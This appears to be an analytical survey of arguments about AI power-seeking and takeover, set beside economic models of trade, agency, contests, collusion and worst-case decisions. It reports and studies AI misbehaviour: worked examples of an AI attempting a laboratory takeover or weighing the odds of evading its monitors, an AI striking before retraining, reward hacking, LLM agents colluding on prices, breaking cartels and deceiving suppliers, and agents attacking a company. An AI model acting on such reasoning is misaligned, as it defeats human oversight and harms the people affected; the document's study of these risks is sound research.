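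Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2. The state from which the AI picks a project has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three random numbers. A move to a state with more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, a move to a state with power 2/3 is twice as likely to be optimal as a move to a state with power 3/4, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

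The theorem assumes that the agent behaves optimally and can see the full state of its environment. Turner and colleagues say that learned behaviour is rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they have no formal account of when one agent's power-seeking disempowers others.

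Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They found the same tendency in a wide range of decision procedures that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing their parameters. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies this to trained systems, provided that they optimise the reward function used in training.

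### Dreamland and other objections to the count

Thorstad replaces Off with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If the laboratory AI can choose among nine dream states and three projects, a dream state has the highest reward in 9 cases out of 12. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland.

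If that conclusion is right, the danger has an easy solution. If it is wrong, presumably because a sophisticated agent would see little difference between dreams, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents do. Turner's thesis does offer a reason to think that the real world is less like Dreamland, namely that an agent can bring about far more outcomes if it gains power. This is plausible, but the number of outcomes matters only if goals are about as likely to favour one outcome as another.

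Gallow also starts from randomly selected desires, and finds that the agent tends to leave less to chance, to preserve its desires, and to choose acts that give it more choices later. He does not find a general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, and concludes that these three biases support Bostrom's fears weakly at best. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the bias towards preserving desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

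Tarsney is more sympathetic. He replaces the Markov model with decision trees, allows any ranking of final outcomes, and finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he proves that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its goals.

A gamble shows why. Suppose the laboratory has five projects. The AI can safely choose between the first two, or it can try to take over the laboratory. The attempt has an even chance of success, which would let it choose any of the five. If it fails, the engineers confine it to the fifth. Assuming that every project is equally likely to be the exceptional one, the AI's chances of getting a project that satisfies it are:

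| The AI's goal | Safe choice | Takeover attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Only one project will do | 40% | 60% |
| Any project but one will do | 100% | 90% |

An AI should attempt the takeover if it is fussy, but not if it is easily satisfied. If the attempt were certain to succeed, though, it would be at least as good as the safe choice for every goal. This fits Tarsney's conclusion that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It also means that we may learn little about strong systems from evidence about weak ones, for which a takeover would be hopeless.

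An agent may also seek some power without seeking so much that it ruins everyone else. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that the AI would care very little about what happens to people, which is impossible to show by counting reward functions.

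### How training can go wrong

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour harming an old lady at a crossing, because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but this does not make decent people likely to harm her. Turner and colleagues accept part of the point, since they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

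Suppose training gives the laboratory AI the intended goal 99% of the time, and with that goal it accepts shutdown. The other 1% of the time, it gets one of the 24 reward functions at random. The chance that it prefers to stay on is then 1% × 18/24, or 0.75%. The theorem helps determine the 18/24, but the 1% matters far more and has to be estimated from evidence about training.

Researchers have seen training fail in two ways on a small scale. In reward mis-specification, the reward measures something other than what the designers care about. Thorstad describes an agent that earned reward for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training but not elsewhere. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were later plentiful, it collected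 them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad replies that many of these examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the disregard for people that the argument needs. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would act like the AI in an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which has to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. GPT-4o refused for sensible moral reasons.

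That is good evidence that a language model can recognise a terrible plan, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do over weeks of unsupervised work. The record of deployed agents is a better guide to that. An agent with bad goals would also have a reason to give the right answer, as Thorstad acknowledges when he discusses deception. Tarsney's version of the premise is easier to defend because he claims only that developers should not be extremely confident, before they deploy an agent, that they have trained out an undesirable tendency. He is unsure how hard alignment will be.

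There is also no theorem about whether the AI would win. Tarsney lists several reasons to expect a catastrophe if a superhuman agent sought power. Its success might leave people permanently without control, it might use its power for goals that are disastrous for them, or it might kill or enslave them to remove a threat. Each reason assumes that the AI has a large advantage over everyone who would resist it, including any rival AIs.

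### Services instead of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) questions whether advanced AI has to be an agent. He points out that the rational, utility-maximising agent began as an idealised model of human decision makers, and that AI technology has produced systems quite unlike minds. He expects general intelligence to come from a large collection of services that each perform bounded tasks, including AI research. He calls these comprehensive AI services. In an earlier talk, EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he says that in this model "agents are not central, they are products".

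In the laboratory, one service would read papers, another would design experiments and a third would order chemicals. None would need a goal that covers the whole enterprise, and the company could replace any of them without meeting resistance. This arrangement is close to the economists' model of AI as capital.

Drexler's model makes it plausible that people could have very capable AI without building one powerful agent, but they may not choose to. A company could spend less on managers by connecting the AI services and giving them a single objective, and the system would then behave much like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. His proposal is probably best read as a design that people would have to maintain against commercial pressure.

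### The same agent in economics

Economists model people as the same kind of utility-maximising agent. In the standard model, a consumer chooses the bundle of goods x with the highest utility U(x), subject to p·x ≤ m, where p is the list of prices and m is the consumer's income. A firm maximises profit within the limits of its technology. Omohundro took his vocabulary from this tradition when he predicted that self-improving systems would represent their goals as "economic utility functions".

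Economists have their own theory of convergent means, turnpike theory, which Turner and colleagues cite. It studies why certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. In a typical turnpike model, a planner with a distant target does best by keeping the economy near the same path of balanced growth for most of the time, almost regardless of the target. Unfamiliarity with the mathematics of choice is therefore a poor explanation for economists' lower concern about AI, although many of them may not know the arguments that others have built on that mathematics.

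The models differ in which entities have a utility function and in what limits an agent's choices. A consumer's budget constraint assumes that property rights hold, since it leaves out the option of stealing the goods. Economists can include theft, and they have modelled crime as a rational choice since Gary Becker's work in the 1960s.

The same method applies to the laboratory AI, which could raise its chance of finding a drug candidate from 60% to 70% by taking the cluster next door. Suppose that if it does, the engineers catch it with probability q and switch it off before it finds anything. Its chance of success is then 0.7 × (1 − q), which is more than 0.6 only if q is below about 14%. Someone who expects monitoring, law and competition to keep q well above 14% can leave the AI's utility function out of the model and lose little, but someone who expects a capable AI to reduce q to nearly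 zero needs to include it.

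## Arguments that markets and many rival AIs would prevent domination

Even if the laboratory AI evaded its own engineers, it would still face every other laboratory and their AIs. Economists who are calm about AI often expect a multipolar balance, in which many AI systems or their owners hold comparable power and check one another. They expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Innovations spread because employees change jobs and rivals copy products. High profits attract competitors, who erode the leader's advantage. Specialised firms buy most of what they need, so even the best of them depends on others. If one firm still gets far ahead, the law protects everyone else's property.

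### How local a sudden gain could be

The first full exchange on this was a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated again live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong. Both expected machines to overtake human intelligence eventually and the world to change quickly when they did. They disagreed about whether one project could start small, improve its AI within days or weeks, and end up more powerful than everyone else combined.

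Hanson did not think a single AI project would come to dominate. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view with the example of the path from gears to the steam engine to the railway, in which many inventors built on each other's work. Hanson thought that a useful mind consists mostly of a huge amount of knowledge and skills, which many teams would build and sell to each other, so a project that didn't trade with others would fall behind. He expected the big change to come from software copies of human brains, which would transform the labour market very fast but leave no single copy in charge.

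Yudkowsky answered that an AI that improves its own design also improves the designer, whereas a steam engine does not make its inventor cleverer. He pointed to human evolution. Human brains are similar in design to those of chimpanzees and only a few times larger, yet people took over the planet, and chimpanzees did not share in the gains through trade. He also doubted that improvements would spread from one AI project to others. People can learn from each other because their brains work alike, but one AI might be unable to use another's parts, and a project with a decisive lead would have no reason to sell them.

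Much of this depends on how fast the leader improves and how fast rivals catch up. Suppose rivals always take six months to reach the leader's current ability. If ability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as they are. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times. Hanson's conclusion therefore requires leaks to speed up as progress does, which might happen if AIs also do the copying.

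So far the evidence favours Hanson. By mid-2026 the leading companies were overtaking each other every month or two, and their models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much as he would have expected. But Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI, which had not happened yet. In his later paper on the returns from using intelligence to produce more intelligence, Yudkowsky called the question an open problem.

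Neither debater neatly represents his discipline. Hanson worked in AI research before he trained as an economist, and he took superintelligence seriously, which surprised other followers of the debate. In a post on the economics site Econlib, one writer agreed with him that a superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but found it odd that he thought one plausible at all.

### Trading with something better at everything

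Even if an AI gets far ahead of people, economists have a standard reason to expect that it would still trade with them, called comparative advantage. A trading partner has a comparative advantage in making something if it has the lower opportunity cost, meaning it gives up less of something else to make it. Even a partner who is better at everything can't have the lower opportunity cost in everything.

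Take a technician and the laboratory AI, which is better both at analysing data and at running experiments:

| | Analyses per hour | Experiments per hour | Cost of one experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 analyses |
| Technician | 1 | 2 | ½ analysis |

The technician and the AI's owner both gain if they trade two analyses for each experiment. In an eight-hour day, the technician runs 16 experiments and trades them for 32 analyses, but could have produced only 8 analyses working alone. The AI's owner gives up 32 analyses for the experiments, when having the AI run them would have meant forgoing 80.

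This works because the AI's time is scarce. If the owner could instead run as many copies as there is energy for, and an hour of the AI and its robots took 2.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh), the technician's 16 experiments would take the AI 48 minutes and use 2 kWh. Nobody would then pay the technician more than the price of 2 kWh for the day's work. If growing the technician's food and heating a room takes 20 kWh a day, that wage is at most a tenth of subsistence.

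Both sides still gain from trade, since a buyer who pays 1.9 kWh saves a little and the technician earns something. But comparative advantage guarantees only that there is something to trade, and wages can still fall below what a worker needs to live. Horses never lost their comparative advantage to tractors, but farmers stopped keeping them once their oats cost more than their ploughing was worth. A technician who owned land, a power station or shares in the AI could live well on the income, so the outcome depends on who owns these assets.

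Yudkowsky's objection also concerns ownership. In the textbook example, each party can either trade or produce alone. The example leaves out the option of taking the other's property, the same omission Byrnes complained of in economics courses. In the energy example, an AI saves at most 2 kWh a day by trading with the technician but could gain 20 by seizing the technician's supply. Trade is the better choice only if somebody enforces the technician's property rights or the AI cares about them.

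Hanson argued in 2009 that AIs would need law to deal with each other, and would hesitate to rob people because doing so would weaken the rules that protect the AIs' own property. Rich but feeble pensioners keep their savings today for roughly this reason. The argument is good if AIs can't easily apply one set of rules to themselves and another to people. But colonial governments often took land from the people living on it while enforcing contracts among settlers quite strictly, and their legal systems survived.

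### Hiring someone cleverer than you

Economists also study what happens when one party works for another and has different aims. Principal-agent theory covers a principal, such as a laboratory, who hires an agent, such as a contractor, and cannot see everything the agent does. (The "agent" here is anyone who acts on another's behalf.)

Suppose careful work costs the contractor $10,000 in effort. The laboratory offers a bonus B and withholds it if it catches the contractor being careless, which happens with probability q. Careful work earns B − $10,000 and careless work earns (1 − q)B, so the contractor is careful only if

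B ≥ $10,000 / q

If q is 25%, the bonus has to be $40,000. The $30,000 left after paying for the effort is an agency rent, the extra money an agent gets because the principal can't see everything.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson used this literature to argue against a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In the scenario, training produces systems that seek influence and game whatever standard people set for them, until, for example, an automated corporation takes the money and runs. Hanson replied that this is an agency problem, and that economists' models of such problems do not predict anything so drastic. Those models already assume selfish, fully rational agents, and he saw nothing in them to suggest that cleverer agents do much more damage.

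Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined this claim in 2020 and concluded that the literature settles very little. Its models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal, and their results tend to change when the assumptions change slightly. Agency rents are also too narrow a measure of the damage, because people in Christiano's scenario also lose control altogether. Carlier and Davidson did think new models could help estimate how much wealth AI agents might accumulate through rents.

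The contractor example suggests they are right. If a more capable agent reduces q from 25% to 1%, the bonus rises to $1 million, and the laboratory may prefer to tolerate carelessness. Even this assumes that the worst the agent can do is work badly and keep the bonus, because the model doesn't include the possibility that it takes over the laboratory.

The theory may still help diagnose problems with AI. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares rewards to incomplete contracts, as Hadfield and Koh do. Human contracts have gaps but still work, partly because courts and custom fill them in. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the theory to scheming, in which AI agents secretly pursue their own goals. It argues that AI researchers have coined terms for behaviour that economists had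 already defined. That makes it hard to claim that economists have no concept of an untrustworthy AI, though having the concept doesn't mean they have a remedy.

### When taking beats trading

Economists have for decades modelled theft and war with contest models, in which each side divides its resources between producing things and fighting over what both sides produce. In 1991 Jack Hirshleifer, who did much to develop these models, found that the poorer side often ends up with more than its share, which he called the "paradox of power". The poorer side has less to lose by fighting, while the richer side has better uses for its resources.

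Suppose a person has 1 unit of resources and an AI has 99. If they put amounts F and G into fighting, the person gets a share F / (F + bG) of everything produced, where b is how much more effective the AI is per unit. In equilibrium the person puts everything into fighting, with these results:

| AI's effectiveness (b) | AI's spending on fighting | Person's income | AI's income |
|---|---|---|---|
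| 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 97 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 98.8 |

If both sides respected property, the person would have 1 unit and the AI 99. When they fight equally well, the AI loses 18 units to lawlessness, so it should want courts. When the AI is 10,000 times better at fighting, it loses only 0.2 units and has almost no reason to care whether courts exist. The economists' models therefore support the balance when the parties are fairly evenly matched in fighting, even if one is far richer, and support it much less when they aren't.

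Caring about the future does not always favor peace. Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas showed in 2000 that it can lead two fully informed sides to choose war, if winning today brings a lasting advantage. For example, suppose two equal sides share an output of 100 a year and each spends 15 on arms, which leaves each with 35. A war would destroy 20 of this year's output, but the winner would keep the rest, and in later years would keep all the output and need no arms. On average, war is worth 25 to each side in the first year, less than the 35 from peace, but 50 in every later year, so sides that care enough about later years would choose war.

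The game theorist Robert Powell traced many wars to a commitment problem. A side that is gaining strength cannot bind itself to be generous later, so the side that is losing strength may attack while it can. Suppose people and AIs will share an output of 100 a year for ten years, and a war would destroy a tenth of the remaining output and leave the rest to the winner. People would have an 80% chance of winning a war today, but only a 20% chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 720 to them. If they wait, they can get at most all of this year's 100 plus whatever the AIs concede next year. The AIs could then expect 648 of the remaining 900 by fighting, which leaves people at most 252, or 352 in total. People therefore attack, although an enforceable promise could have left both sides better off.

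If people's chances fell only to 78%, they could take this year's 100 and still expect 632 from fighting next year, so they would do better to wait. Powell attributes the danger to a large and rapid shift in power, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about. The logic also applies to an AI that expects its developers to retrain it soon, since it is then the side that will soon lose its chance to act.

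### Legal rights for AIs

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed a way out of this trap in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). The law treats an AI as property, so its owner can delete it at any time and keep whatever it earns. An AI with goals that people dislike would therefore have little to gain from peace, and people who knew about its goals would have strong reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. If mutual peace is worth 3 to each side, striking first is worth 5, being struck first is worth 0, and mutual attack is worth 1, then each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

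They would give AIs the right to hold property, make contracts and sue for damages. If trade adds 3 to the value of peace for each side, peace is worth 6 to each, and neither side gains by striking first at a peaceful partner. Trade wouldn't be credible without these rights, because an AI won't work for a promised payment if the person who promised it can delete the AI instead.

With these numbers, mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack. Rights would make peace possible, but each side would still have to expect the other to keep it. The proposal also depends on people having something to sell, and the technician's 2 kWh a day is a weak incentive. It seems most promising for AIs that are capable enough to bargain but not to win a conflict. One drawback is that an AI with property rights can accumulate wealth, which is one of the means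 to which instrumental convergence applies.

### Whether rival AIs stay rivals

A balance among AIs protects people only if the AIs keep each other in check. Lewis Hammond and colleagues published a taxonomy in 2025 of three ways groups of AI agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), which draws on that taxonomy, defines collusion as undesired cooperation between autonomous agents. Collusion has been studied most in pricing.

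Two sellers can keep prices high without any agreement if each expects the other to punish a price cut. Suppose high prices bring each a profit of 50 per period. A seller who undercuts makes 80 once, and then 30 per period in the price war that follows. Undercutting gains 30 now and loses 20 in every later period, so it doesn't pay if the seller values profit next period at least 60% as much as the same profit now.

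Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would find this out for themselves. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. The instructions told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation, and they could communicate only through their prices. Prices settled well above the competitive level. One version of the instructions stressed profit, and another mentioned that lower prices sell more. Under the first, total profits came close to those of a monopoly.

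The agents wrote notes to themselves between periods. Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The agent then set higher prices, so the concern about price wars expressed in the agents' notes was at least partly a cause of the high prices. The pricing results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

Real markets are less uniform, and Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers. They mostly used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and told them to care about profits over longer or shorter periods:

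| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one much smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent, one simpler learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

This gives some support to the argument for competition, since five sellers were enough to bring prices down. But when the models differed in ability, the larger one led, the smaller one followed, and the collusion continued.

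In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put models from four companies into markets with four sellers. All-Claude and all-Gemini markets captured 72–79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, all-DeepSeek markets captured 24%, and all-GPT markets captured none, though GPT's prices drifted above the monopoly level. Adding Gemini to a market tended to increase collusion, and adding Claude tended to reduce it. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. If a regulator relied on diversity alone, the result would depend on which models firms chose.

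How AI agents are set up also affects whether they compete on price. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues studied sellers of identical goods, a setting where most standard pricing algorithms end up charging close to cost. Language model agents that saw the raw price history and named one price every period kept prices high. Agents that saw only summaries and chose a range of prices every 25 or 50 periods competed, and their prices fell. When the researchers mixed the two setups, one agent sometimes held its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost.

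AI agents can collude by dividing markets as well as by fixing prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents divided the market between them when they chose how much of several goods to sell. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals in a simulated vending-machine business.

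A later round of the same test, in July 2026, shows how fragile an AI cartel can be. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors not to sell drinks below $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the management and asked for Opus to be punished. Opus proposed or joined cartels in all six runs and broke 11 agreements itself. The models knew they were in a simulation, so this is weak evidence about what they would do with a real shop. It may also date quickly, because *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from Andon Labs, the company that runs the test, found no collusion among those three models in September, although all of them deceived their suppliers.

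These experiments undermine the assumption that separate owners are enough to keep AIs competing. They don't show that AIs would join in a takeover, since the pricing agents were doing what their owners asked, with results their owners would have welcomed. But AIs can also cooperate against their instructions, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked the company Hugging Face.

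Shared flaws may also keep AIs from checking each other. If ten independent AIs each have a 10% chance of missing an attack, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If the ten are copies of one model, that chance could be as high as 10%. Christiano's scenario ends with such a correlated failure, from which people can no longer recover.

### Losing control without a takeover

Even if rival AIs keep one another in check, people might still lose influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, firms and governments will no longer need people, and people will lose much of their influence over them. This could happen without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in ability.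 A company that kept people in charge out of principle would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that did so might fall behind its neighbours.

Here competition, the economists' main safeguard, causes the harm. One route to that harm is the low wage in the energy example. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this route, in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work until they cannot afford basic needs. The remedies it considers mostly concern how societies adopt AI and provide for people, because there is no single rogue system to switch off.

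Kulveit and colleagues think prevention would take regulation, international coordination and much new research. They argue from incentives and don't estimate how strong the effect would be. Governments do respond to people they don't need, such as pensioners, as long as those people can vote. Oil states are a less encouraging precedent, since many collect little tax from their citizens and give them little say.

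*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. This assumption is a weakness because millions of people who have lost their wages but can still vote could interrupt that progress. The scenarios therefore require people's political power to fade before they use it.

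## Reasoning from the worst case and reasoning from equilibrium

The argument for a multipolar balance describes what rivals usually do, and a single AI that acted differently might defeat it. People's working habits may affect how much weight they give that possibility. A computer security specialist looks for the one way a system could fail, while an applied economist asks what most people will do once prices and policies have adjusted.

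### Looking for the flaw and comparing at the margin

*The Security Mindset* (Schneier 2008) illustrates how security specialists think with the example of a toy ant farm. The box contained a card to send to the company, which would then mail the ants. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail, but Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. Several readers objected that good engineers think about failure too. Another replied that engineers mostly plan for hazards such as floods and lightning, which don't deliberately target weak points.

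*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a program that accepts about 10^2400 different inputs, 10^100 of which make it misbehave. Someone who tried a billion random inputs every second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understood the program might find one. Years of normal use therefore prove little about whether the program is safe, and a security specialist treats a design as unsafe until somebody can explain why it is safe.

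Yudkowsky wants that explanation to rest on as few assumptions as possible. Someone once told him that an AI was unlikely to improve dangerously fast overnight. He replied that developers should not have to guess, and that the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer.

Economists tend to weigh the cost of more protection against the losses it would prevent. A comment on the LessWrong post *security mindset and the logistic success curve* points out that large companies lose money to fraud every year and tolerate it because it is a tiny share of their costs. A company should spend another $1 million on checks if that would prevent $3 million of fraud, but it should not spend the next $1 million if that would prevent only $500,000. An economist would also ask where the fraudsters go next, since tighter checks at one bank may send them to another.

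This works because the losses are small and frequent, so the company can learn from last year's losses and adjust, but it works much less well for a loss that nobody survives.

Schneier suspected that the security mindset is far harder to teach than cryptography, although instructors at the University of Washington were trying to teach it in a course. If he was right, many security specialists had the mindset before they were trained, which favours selection over training as an explanation for it.

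### One decision under three rules

Suppose a regulator has to decide how a company may use the laboratory AI. If the AI works alone, it brings $100 million in benefits and a 1% chance of a serious accident each year. If a person has to approve each action, the benefits fall to $60 million and the chance of an accident to 0.1%. A ban eliminates both the benefits and the risk. The few accidents on record each cost $1 billion.

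The first rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. In millions of dollars:

AI alone: 100 − 1% × 1,000 = 90

With approval: 60 − 0.1% × 1,000 = 59

Under this rule, the regulator lets the AI work alone.

Under maximin, the regulator picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of $900 million if the AI works alone, $940 million with approval, and zero with a ban, so the regulator bans the AI. Approval comes last, even though it makes accidents ten times rarer, because maximin ignores probabilities.

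The third rule is expected value with a fat-tailed loss, which means that enormous losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose 80% of accidents cost $1 billion, and each tenfold larger loss is a fifth as likely as the one before. Each step then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the previous step, and the best policy depends on where the regulator stops counting:

| Largest loss counted | AI alone ($ million) | With approval ($ million) | Best policy |
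|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 92 | 59 | AI alone |
| $10 billion | 76 | 58 | AI alone |
| $100 billion | 44 | 54 | Approval |
| $1 trillion | −20 | 48 | Approval |
| $10 trillion | −148 | 35 | Approval |
| $100 trillion | −404 | 10 | Approval |
| $1,000 trillion | −916 | −42 | Ban |

The figure in the last row equals about eight years of world output. The company cannot lose more than it owns, which is far less, so it would ignore any losses beyond that amount. Economists would see this as a reason to have a regulator.

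If the tail were thinner, with each tenfold larger loss a hundredth as likely as the one before, an accident would cost $1.1 billion on average, and letting the AI work alone would be best however far the table went. The record can't show which tail is right, because three accidents in a row that cost $1 billion each have a 97% chance under the thin tail and a 51% chance under the fat one.

### Economists' own worst cases

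Economists have worst-case rules too. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a theory of maxmin expected utility, for people who cannot settle on one set of probabilities. Such a person finds the lowest expected utility each option could have across a range of probabilities, and picks the option where it is highest. Suppose the regulator thinks the chance of an accident is between 0.1% and 10% if the AI works alone, and between 0.01% and 1% with approval. If an accident costs $1 billion, the lowest expected values are 0 for the AI alone, $50 million with approval, and 0 for a ban, so the regulator would require approval. The theory also explains why many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, which is called ambiguity aversion.

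Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who have both won the Nobel prize in economics, adapted robust control from engineering. Their decision maker has a model but doesn't fully trust it, and imagines an opponent who chooses the true probabilities to do as much harm as possible. The opponent pays a price for moving away from the model:

max over a, min over p: EU(a; p) + θ × D(p, q)

Here a is the option, q is the model's probabilities, p is the opponent's, D measures how far apart they are, and θ is how much the decision maker trusts the model. When θ is 1,000 (in millions of dollars), the opponent can raise the chance of an accident from 1% to only 2.7%, and the regulator lets the AI work alone. When θ is 200, the opponent raises it to 60%, and approval is best. When θ is 50, the regulator bans the AI. So the same formula gives all three policies, and the disagreement is over how far to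 trust the model.

### The dismal theorem

The best-known worst-case argument in economics is about climate change. Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) starts from uncertainty about how much people will be able to consume in two centuries. A standard model describes future growth with a bell curve with a known spread. Weitzman assumes instead that people have to estimate the spread from limited data. The true spread might be wider than their estimate, so they have to average over many bell curves, including some very wide ones, and the average has a fat tail.

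He also assumes, as economists usually do, that losing a little consumption hurts more when people are already poor. As disasters get larger, their probability then falls more slowly than the harm from losing a bit more consumption rises. Added up over all possible disasters, the harm is infinite, so people would give up any amount today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. No finite amount of data changes this, because extreme disasters are too rare to reveal the shape of the tail.

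Weitzman gets a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption. The minimum depends on λ, the rate at which people would trade consumption for a lower risk of losing civilisation. His dismal theorem is that the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ does.

In one of his examples, λ is 1,000 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. Under his assumptions, with today's consumption set to 1, utility is 1,001 − 1/C. Utility today is therefore 1,000, and the risk lowers expected utility by 5. Cutting consumption to a sixth also reduces utility by 5, so people would give up as much as 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. Nobody knows the right λ for a civilisation, and the same calculation gives 33% if λ is 100, roughly the value that studies of individual lives suggest, and 98% if it is 10,000.

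William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, had already argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are limited. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows that a fat tail is not enough. Suppose the probability of a very low level of consumption c is proportional to c^k, and its utility is −c^(1−α), where a higher α means more aversion to risk. Expected utility is finite only if

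k + 2 − α > 0

Expected utility is finite if k is 1.5 and α is 2.5, but minus infinity if k is 1 and α is 3.5. Both tails are fat, but the second is fatter and people fear it more.

Nordhaus also finds it unrealistic to treat zero consumption as infinitely bad, because people would then spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely it was to hit. He points out that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect what people do about the others. He uses the term "strong tail dominance" for cases where the best policy keeps changing as people consider rarer events, as it does in the regulator's table. When he examined historical collapses in consumption, their tail did not seem fat enough for the theorem to apply.

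Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answers that he cares more about the idea than the mathematics. Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in his climate models, so Weitzman argues that if the function gives absurd results in extreme cases, Nordhaus's results depend on it too. This seems right, since removing the infinity still leaves a very large number that depends on the chosen cutoff. But Nordhaus is also right that a theorem that doesn't include policies can't be used to choose between them.

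Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen disasters that might be as bad as extreme climate change. He was more worried about the climate, but admitted this might be little more than intuition. He judges these risks by how much people know that would limit the damage. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past impacts, but there is no comparable record for AI more capable than people, so by his test AI is a strong candidate for concern. He also asks how to compare the climate's fat tail with the fat tails of proposed remedies, such as nuclear power. AI raises the same difficulty, because it might prevent other catastrophes.

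Both men were economists who used expected utility and looked at much the same climate studies. Economics training is evidently compatible with either attitude to the worst case.

### Uncertainty as a reason to go ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen, who has also asked people who fear AI for a formal model, takes uncertainty as a reason to worry less. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argues that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He thinks people who argue about extinction for long become too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe destruction than how a future society would hold together. He supports alignment work and has funded some, but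 he would "take the plunge" with AI. The philosophy news site Daily Nous (2023) read the post as a call for humility about broad judgments of the technology, good or bad.

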